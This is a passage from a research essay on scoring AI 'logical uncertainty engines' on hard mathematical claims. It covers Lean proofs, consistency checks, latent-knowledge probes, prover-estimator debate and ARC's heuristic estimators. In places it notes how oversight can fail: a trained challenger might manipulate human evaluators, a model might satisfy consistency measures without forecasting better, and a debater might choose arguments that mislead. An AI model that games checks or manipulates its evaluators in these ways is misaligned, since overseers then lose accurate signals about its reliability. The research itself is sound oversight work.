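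A prover who claimed the total was 5 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point. Unless the checker happened to pick that point, the prover would be left with another false claim, which the direct calculation at the end would expose. With 100 variables the sum has 2^100 terms, but the proof takes only 100 rounds.

Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found such a proof for the permanent, and Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every claim a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take an enormous amount of time. Proposals for debate between AI models build on similar ideas. But an honest prover still has to do the computation, so the method doesn't cover claims whose answers nobody can compute.

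A checker can verify a formal proof without questioning a prover. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, usually far faster than anyone could find it. A checker given a Lean proof of a claim can confirm that the claim is true, even if finding the proof would have taken far more resources than the checker has.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that report progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that these cover about 42% of the main results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three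 manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

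A checker could use the results with Lean proofs to test an engine that had never seen them. These results are all true, so an engine that gave every claim a probability of 100% would get a perfect score. To prevent this, the checker could toss a coin for each result and ask about either the result or its negation. Counting the results without Lean proofs as true would put an unknown number of errors in the answer key.

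The test would still favour claims that this model could prove. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would at least let a checker see what the sample leaves out.

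A Lean proof also settles only the statement written in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the right factors. Lean accepted this proof, which was no evidence that the original argument was correct. *Unit* (2026), which describes another program for checking formal proofs, makes the same distinction.

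They found similar differences in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Hansen nevertheless thinks that the Lean code contains a real solution to the problem, Hindustan Times reports. The Lean proof doesn't have to follow the paper's argument to be useful for scoring an engine, because the score depends only on whether the claim is true. But the engine has to be asked about the exact claim proved in Lean. If the checker asked about the four-derivative estimate and took the answer from the five-derivative one, it would be scoring the engine on a different claim from the one it asked about.

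Formal proof can't supply answers for claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved, or for claims whose proofs are unavailable. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it, so other people could not use the result to test an engine. For the 10^100th digit of pi, the only known kind of proof is the calculation itself, which is too long to carry out or check.

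## Can consistency checks replace known answers?

An engine's probabilities for the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi should add up to 100%. If they add up to 120%, you can tell that something is wrong with them without knowing the digit. A consistency check tests whether several of the engine's probabilities together obey the laws of probability and logic. Consistency checks can cover hard claims as well as easy ones, so Christiano proposed using the checks to train an engine.

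### A predictor and a challenger

In *Learning and logic*, Christiano describes two programs that learn together. The predictor P assigns probabilities to logical sentences, and the challenger A looks for inconsistencies among those probabilities. Variables in a sentence range over everything, so "x + 0 = x" means that the equation holds for every x. The setup also includes a growing list of observations, which are sentences known to be true.

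A can issue four kinds of challenge:

1. For any sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
2. For any sentence φ with a variable x, and any term t, P(φ and φ[t]) = P(φ), where φ[t] is φ with t in place of x.
3. If φ and ψ are obviously equivalent, P(φ) = P(ψ).
4. If φ is an observation, P(φ) = 1.

In each round A picks a challenge, and P gives a probability for each sentence in it, as if separate copies of P were answering. If the answers break the rule, P receives a penalty and A receives a reward. Christiano suggests using the KL divergence between P's answers and the nearest consistent ones as the penalty. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If P gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, the nearest consistent answers are 45% and 55%, and the penalty is about 0.01. If P gives 90% to both, the penalty is about 0.74.

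If A could use only the fourth kind of challenge, the method would amount to ordinary training on known answers. With the other kinds, A can do more. For example, it can carry out a computation one step at a time and force P to be right about the result.

If P never breaks any of the rules, its probabilities correspond to a distribution over models, which are possible worlds that settle every sentence as true or false and agree with all the observations. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. The first rule lets us divide 100% between the worlds where one sentence is true and those where it is false, then divide each part again using another sentence, and so on, without gaining or losing any probability. The other rules give impossible worlds a probability of zero. For example, the second rule makes "x + 0 = x" as probable as "x + 0 = x, and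 5 + 0 = 5". By the first rule, worlds where x + 0 = x holds in general but fails for 5 must then have probability zero.

P can't reach this state, because it would need the result of every computation. Christiano expects P's probabilities to always contain inconsistencies, and A to always be able to find some of them. Training will keep fixing the latest ones without ever finishing. The only guarantee is that P is consistent on the kinds of question A tends to generate.

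### A contradiction spread over a million steps

The four rules don't include mathematical induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Suppose P assigns probability 1 to 0 having some property and to n + 1 having it whenever n does, but probability 0 to 1,000,000 having it. Christiano points out that A can expose this by binary search. A queries P about 500,000, keeps whichever half of the range contains the larger drop in probability, and repeats. After about 20 queries, A has found a number n for which P assigns a higher probability to n having the property than to n + 1 having it. This contradicts the probability of 1 that P assigned to n + 1 having the property whenever n does.

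However, the drop may be tiny. If P's confidence falls evenly from 100% at 0 to 0% at 1,000,000, its confidence at neighbouring numbers differs by only one millionth. In the middle of the range, the KL penalty is roughly the square of that difference, or one trillionth.

Long computations have the same structure, since each step follows from the one before by a simple rule. P could assign probability 1 to the starting point and to every rule, be wrong about the result, and still miss each check on neighbouring steps by only a tiny amount. With 10^100 steps, a binary search for a drop in probability between neighbouring steps would take only about 333 questions, but the drop it found could be as small as 10^−100.

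Christiano remarks that a cleverer challenger can keep the reduction "at-most-linear", but he doesn't give its strategy. One way is to ask about combined claims. A starts with "every number passes the property on, 0 has it and 1,000,000 lacks it", to which P should give a high probability. A splits this claim according to whether 500,000 has the property, keeps the more probable part, and repeats. If P's answers are consistent along the way, after 20 splits about a millionth of the probability is left on "every number passes the property on, n has it and n + 1 lacks it". This is a contradiction and should have probability zero. Near zero, the KL penalty is roughly proportional to the error, so P's penalty is about a millionth instead of a trillionth. Over 10^100 steps, though, even a linear reduction makes the penalty too small to detect in training.

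### Relevance and statistical patterns

Christiano thought the most serious problem was relevance, and wrote that without a solution "the whole thing is useless". A is rewarded for any inconsistency, including ones unrelated to the claim somebody wants to know about. He considered rewarding A more for sentences that are informative about that claim according to P, and training a third function to judge relevance, but he saw no principled reason to expect either to work.

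He also worried about patterns that no logical rule captures. The engine that gives a 90% probability to 3↑↑↑3 beginning with a 1 could divide the other 10% among the remaining digits, and its probabilities would add up correctly. Only 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1, which is a statistical objection to the 90%, but A can't turn it into a proof of inconsistency. P might learn to use such statistics, but A's challenges give it no incentive to do so. The traders in logical induction can exploit statistical patterns, but only because the answers eventually arrive.

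Christiano suggested that a judge trained on human evaluations could accept a wider range of arguments that P's beliefs are inconsistent. A powerful challenger would then have a reason to manipulate the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh partial inconsistencies, a problem that doesn't arise in logic, where a set of beliefs is either consistent or not.

The 90% engine also shows a more basic limit of consistency checks, which is that probabilities can be consistent and still wrong. Complete consistency would rule this out for any claim a computation can settle, but a checker can test only a limited number of sentences, so it will miss any error that only a longer argument would reveal.

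### Tests on chess programs and forecasters

The outcome of a chess position under perfect play is a mathematical fact, but nobody can compute it for most positions. A chess program that estimates the outcome is therefore much like a logical uncertainty engine. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it can't change who should win. Yet in a test of 200,000 random positions of this kind, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

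Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with an algorithm that evolves positions to make the inconsistency as large as possible. It found up to nine times as many large failures, but fewer small ones. This somewhat supports Christiano's idea of training a challenger, because the worst failures were so rare that random tests mostly missed them.

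They then asked GPT-4, a language model, to forecast future events. To improve its consistency, they told it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The table shows how often its answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | Ordinary instructions | Told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 10.9% | 2.9% |
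| Different wordings of a question | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped only with the rule it targeted. The increases in the other two rows are small in absolute terms (from 13 to 18 questions out of 104, and from 30 to 35 sets out of 51), so they may be noise. But we can train an engine on only a finite list of checks, and we want the improvement to spread to checks outside that list.

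Consistency would still be useful if it indicated accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions about events that had since happened. They measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If the forecaster gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation, this is

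−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 50% and 60%, the profit is about 0.01, almost the same as the KL penalty above, and they count any profit at least that large as a failure. For five of their ten checks, the table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed on questions from forecasting websites, and how strongly inconsistency correlated with a poor Brier score across the forecasters they compared. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly.

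| Check | Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(X reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| And | P(X and Y) lies within the limits set by P(X) and P(Y) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
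| Expected evidence | P(X) is the average of P(X given Y) and P(X given not Y), weighted by P(Y) and P(not Y) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Some of this is only because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The error rate on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the same questions. A second measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check looks the most promising, but Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters.

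A correlation among existing forecasters also doesn't show that making one more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several logically related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues expect it to be hard to pass many different checks without a coherent picture of the world, but acknowledge that a model trained for consistency could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting better. They suggest training an adversary, much like Christiano's challenger, to invent checks that the forecaster will fail.

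### Searching inside a model for consistent answers

A language model may contain information about whether a claim is true that doesn't appear in its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find it using only consistency. They give the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way). A small function called a probe turns each set of activations into a probability, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". They adjust the probe to minimise

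(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents a probe from achieving a perfect loss by always returning 50%. The method, contrast-consistent search, had an average accuracy of 71.2% over ten sets of questions and five models. Reading off the models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the reported accuracies use whichever labelling was more accurate on each test.

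The second term is a problem for calibration. If an engine has no information about whether a far-off digit of pi is even, it should assign 50% to each answer, which incurs a penalty of 0.25. A probe that assigned 100% to one answer and 0% to the other would incur no penalty, even if it picked the wrong one.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the minimum loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. If the probe sets p₊ to 1 when a question has the feature and to 0 when it doesn't, and sets p₋ to the opposite, both terms of the loss are zero. So a low loss doesn't show that a probe tracks truth rather than, say, whether the question has an even number of letters.

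Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and the probes' accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect which word was there. In another experiment, they inserted a sentence stating whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. An engine could likewise report what a typical mathematician would believe, since those beliefs are also mostly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to face the same difficulty.

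A later method relies on more than logical rules. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels, each given the rest) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts, and a contradiction might be two different answers to one problem that both have the label "true". The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. Training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on correct ones for judging solutions to school mathematics problems. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

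Wen and colleagues' method failed completely on a task designed to be impossible, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They conclude that the method works only for concepts that are already salient to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for relying on the model in this way. It defines the most coherent set of answers as the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and argues that this model is the best available guide because it has learned from the most data. This argument is less reassuring for a hard mathematical claim if nothing in the training data bears on it.

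Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets are too easy for these methods, and they made three harder kinds. Some contained a distracting feature, such as a character who agrees with one of two solutions chosen at random. In others, nearly all the training examples were correct, or nearly all were incorrect. The third kind mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, and a good method should give the value judgements intermediate scores because there is no fact to be confident about. No method did reliably well on any of these, including a probe trained on easy labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger. Combining such labels with consistency, or combining several probes, only partly helped. The political test is the closest to what an engine needs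 to do, because an engine has to be confident about some claims and unsure about others.

### Debating the probabilities

Consistency checks are stronger if they end in a claim the checker can verify. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue in front of a human judge. One model can break a claim into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to dispute, and they continue until the dispute is simple enough to judge. Unlike in an interactive proof, the judge can rely on an opponent to find the flaw.

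But a debater's opponent may not be able to find the false subclaim in an argument. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick primality test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten subclaims is false, but neither debater can factor the number, so neither knows which.

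*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the opponent be unsure. The prover, Alice, says whether a claim is true and divides it into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They divide that subclaim in turn, for d levels, until a human judges the last one directly. At each level, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities move from his previous estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they move the other way.

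If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, leaving Bob off by only 10 points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by about 1 point. So she earns very little by hiding it.

The main theorem needs two assumptions about honest arguments. Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove that:

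- An honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob holds her average to at most (the share of claims she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. He needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows as η shrinks and rises exponentially with q.

The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even if the argument isn't stable. If both assumptions hold for nearly all claims, and training gives Alice the best strategy against a Bob who responds to it, she answers nearly all of them correctly. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier preprint.

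Stability is a reasonable assumption when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. A mathematical proof is different because one wrong step invalidates it. If a proof has ten parts and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is wrong, each part has a 10% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 10. With a million steps, split into tens over six levels, the honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 10^−7. This is the same kind of dilution as in Christiano's induction example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for less exact ones.

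Bob's job is close to that of a logical uncertainty engine. His probabilities only have to pass a version of Dwork and colleagues' blind test, with Alice as the observer, and don't have to be close to the truth for each claim. However, the proof constructs such a Bob using correct answers that would take exponential computation to find. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but doesn't show whether training would produce one. And if Alice doesn't know the answer either, as with the 10^100th digit of pi, the guarantee for honest arguments doesn't apply.

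## Can estimates for hard claims be derived instead of learned?

Few hard claims come with a theorem like the one behind the 30.1% for 3↑↑↑3. But mathematicians often argue for a probability without proving anything. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how a computer could evaluate these heuristic arguments, much as it can already check proofs.

The main step in most of these arguments is multiplication. If we know the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, our best guess for the probability that both are true is P(A) × P(B). Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. Anyone who notices a connection between A and B has to revise the guess. A reader can see which claims the argument treats as independent and look for connections it has missed, which is impossible with an engine that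 returns only a number.

### Sums of two powers

Fermat's last theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, but a rough count of how many solutions to expect takes only a few lines.

For n = 3, a = 8 and b from 1 to 8, the eight sums 8³ + b³ lie between 513 and 1,024, a range of 512 numbers that contains two cubes, 729 and 1,000. If the sums were random numbers from this range, each would have a 2/512 chance of being a cube, so the expected number of solutions would be 8 × 2/512, or about 0.03. There are no solutions, although 8³ + 6³ = 728 is only one less than 729.

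In general, the a sums lie in a range of a^n numbers, which contains about (2^(1/n) − 1) × a n-th powers. The expected number of solutions for each a is therefore about

a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / a^n = (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2)

For small a, the number of powers has to be rounded down. When n = 4, for example, the range contains no fourth power until a reaches 6. Adding up the contributions, and treating different values of a as independent, gives these probabilities:

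| n | Expected solutions for each large a | Probability of any solution | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 100% | infinitely many |
| 3 | 0.26/a | 100% | none |
| 4 | 0.19/a² | 2.8% | none |
| 5 | 0.15/a³ | 0.14% | none |
| 6 or more | smaller still | 0.005% in total | none |

The count gives the right prediction for every n except 3. For n of 4 or more, the expected total is finite and small. For n = 3 it grows without limit, but very slowly, reaching about 1 solution for a up to 100, 2 for a up to 10,000 and 3 for a up to a million. If the argument were sound, the probability of finding no solutions up to a million would be about 5%, so finding none would be only weak evidence against it.

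The count is wrong because it treats the solutions for different values of a as independent. An algebraic formula turns any solution of a³ + b³ = c³ into a larger one, and mathematicians have proved that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. An engine that relied on the count alone would have assigned a probability of 100% to a false claim and received a log score of minus infinity.

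Christiano and colleagues say that these probabilities cover only the luck of where the powers happen to fall, not the possibility that somebody will find a new connection and overturn the estimate. Even an estimate of 100% is therefore open to revision.

A similar count did better on a conjecture of Euler's from 1769, that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The expected number of solutions for each a is again proportional to 1/a, which suggests that there are infinitely many but that they are rare. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is

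95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

An engine that extrapolated from small cases would have reached the same wrong conclusion as Euler, and the early tables of elliptic curve ranks would also have misled it.

### Twin primes

Primes near N have a density of about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent for x near N, both would be true with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². The same reasoning would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. A useful estimate has to account for this kind of dependence between claims.

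For twin primes, evenness helps. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the estimate. Division by 3 lowers it. A third of all numbers x are such that 3 divides neither x nor x + 2, whereas independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so this multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corresponding factors for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36, and the product over all primes is about 1.32. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters in the long run. Adding up the probabilities for all numbers up to N gives:

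| N | Independence alone | With the factor of 1.32 | Actual number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10^9 | 2,594,294 | 3,425,308 | 3,424,506 |
| 10^12 | 1,416,743,458 | 1,870,559,867 | 1,870,585,220 |

Independence alone gives a figure about a quarter too low. The corrected estimate is off by 1% at a million and by about 0.001% at a trillion. The correction factor of 1.32 comes entirely from divisibility and was not fitted to the counts. The same argument applies to numbers with 10^20 digits, which no computer could test, and implies that about one in 4 × 10^40 of them begins a twin prime pair.

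### What is a heuristic estimator?

A proof checker can return only "true", "false" or "unknown". A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a claim or a quantity together with a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess. Without any arguments it returns a default, and whenever somebody adds an argument, it returns a new guess that takes all of them into account. Christiano and colleagues work through some revisions for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴:

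| Argument added | Probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| The count above | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 and b ≤ 6 | 2.3% |
| Dividing out common factors turns any solution into a smaller one, so only pairs with no common factor count (about 61% of pairs) | 1.4% |
| Sums and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 after division by 5 | 2.2% |

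Checking a modest number of further cases brings the probability that there is no solution for any n above 3 to 99.99%.

Revisions can be far larger than this. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of completed sudoku grids. The true number is about 6.67 × 10^21. Treating all 27 rules (one for each row, column and box) as independent gives 0.00003 grids. Counting the ways to fill the boxes correctly, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. But the rows aren't independent of each other, because if three side-by-side boxes and two of the rows through them are correct, the third row must be too. The same is true of the columns. If we count exactly how often all the rows are correct, do the same for the columns, and assume independence only between rows and columns, we get 6.66 × 10^21, within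 0.2% of the true number.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some version of that proof keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments it sees.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
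- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Their own candidate tracks averages, covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together) and similar measures for larger groups, and assumes that any it has not calculated are zero. This can make its estimate for the average of a square negative, even though a square can't be negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z, and nobody has calculated it for X and Z. The method then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2.

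*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles Kosoy's condition that no efficient test can find a pattern in the errors. The paper's attempt to state the requirement precisely ran into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments, and the right formulation is still open.

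### Rare outputs of neural networks

Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to use such estimates to make AI systems safer. A neural network is a precisely defined function, so if the distribution of inputs and what counts as a disastrous output are also precisely defined, the probability of a disastrous output is a mathematical quantity. People usually estimate it by running the network on random inputs, but a test on 10,000 inputs reveals little about outputs that occur once in a billion runs.

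Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a particular rare output. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to numbers inside the network and uses it to estimate probabilities too small to observe. It did better than ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling, which favours inputs more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias, did better still. The best method in this comparison therefore still relied on running the model on examples.

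The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that, given a short enough explanation of a particular network's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time. The estimator must also be mechanistic, which loosely means that it never relies on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

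An example from ARC, based on Pólya's conjecture, assigns each number up to 2^30 a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value. Someone who samples m numbers divides the sum of their values by m. A mechanistic estimator starts from 0, because there is no reason to favour either sign. It divides the same sum by 2^30, so each sampled number changes the estimate only by its own share of the average.

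The most developed result so far is by Wilson Wu (not Gabriel Wu, who wrote the thesis), Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if a unit's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit replaces negative numbers with 0, we can calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running any inputs through the network.

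For networks with n units per layer, they proved that their algorithm reaches an average squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and certain smooth units, and requires ε to be small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer and equal computation for both methods, the algorithm's error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

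The gains were especially clear for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

These guarantees apply to networks with random weights, and training gives a network structure that the algorithm does not take into account. ARC hopes to explain that structure by following the training process, using no more computation than the training itself. But a researcher at ARC later wrote that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

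### Does this avoid transfer?

A mechanistic estimator doesn't extrapolate from easy cases, so in a narrow sense it avoids transfer. But somebody still has to find the relevant arguments. Before anyone noticed the formula that links solutions of a³ + b³ = c³, the best available estimate was a 100% chance that positive integer solutions exist, and nothing in the estimate showed that an important argument was missing.

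ARC replies that when a heuristic argument fails, there is always a better argument that explains why. Christiano and colleagues support this with the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 after division by 4 slightly more often than they leave 1. Mathematicians took many decades to find a heuristic explanation. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities now have one.

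Even if this is true of every regularity, it helps only someone who finds the better argument in time. Chebyshev saw there was something to explain because he could count primes. With a hard claim, nobody sees the estimate fail, so nobody knows to look for an explanation.

Selectively chosen arguments can also bias the estimate, even if all of them are valid. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and an estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a correct proof has moved the estimate away from the truth. Someone who wanted a high estimate could reveal only the terms that are +1.

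Letting two opponents choose the arguments does not solve this. Suppose a sum has 300 unknown terms, 100 equal to 2 and 200 equal to −1, so the total is 0. The estimator counts each unrevealed term as 0. Each round, one side reveals a 2 and the other reveals a −1, so the estimate rises by 1 and reaches 100 after 100 rounds. The second side can bring it back to 0 only by revealing the remaining 100 terms. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example with an infinite sum, in which the estimate grows forever although the true total is almost certainly finite.

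They reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. If somebody did, we should also consider how that person chose them, which their estimators cannot do. They think estimates fail to converge only for badly behaved quantities, and they acknowledge that if this happened for quantities in general, it would call the whole project into question.

People trust heuristic arguments partly because such arguments have worked where someone could check them. Mathematicians believe the twin prime estimate more firmly because it matches actual counts of twin primes. Wu and colleagues judged their algorithm's accuracy against about 17 billion random samples per network. They found that without two corrections suggested by their theory, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider. Anyone who uses such methods where sampling is impossible is relying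 on a record from easier cases, just like someone who trusts a logical uncertainty engine.

The track record of heuristic arguments is also hard to measure. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they can't rule out their own bias or tell how often equally convincing arguments support false claims.

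The method's track record is still better evidence for trusting it on hard cases than an engine's scores are, because people can read the method's assumptions and the same assumption may have been tested in many different problems. Wu and colleagues have also proved that the method works on average for random networks.

A checker might combine the two approaches by training an engine to supply arguments and using a fixed estimator to turn them into a probability. Nobody would then have to trust the engine's own estimates. But an engine rewarded for accuracy on easy claims might learn to find only the arguments that matter for those claims. On a hard claim, the checker would have no direct way to tell whether the engine had left out an argument that would change the answer.
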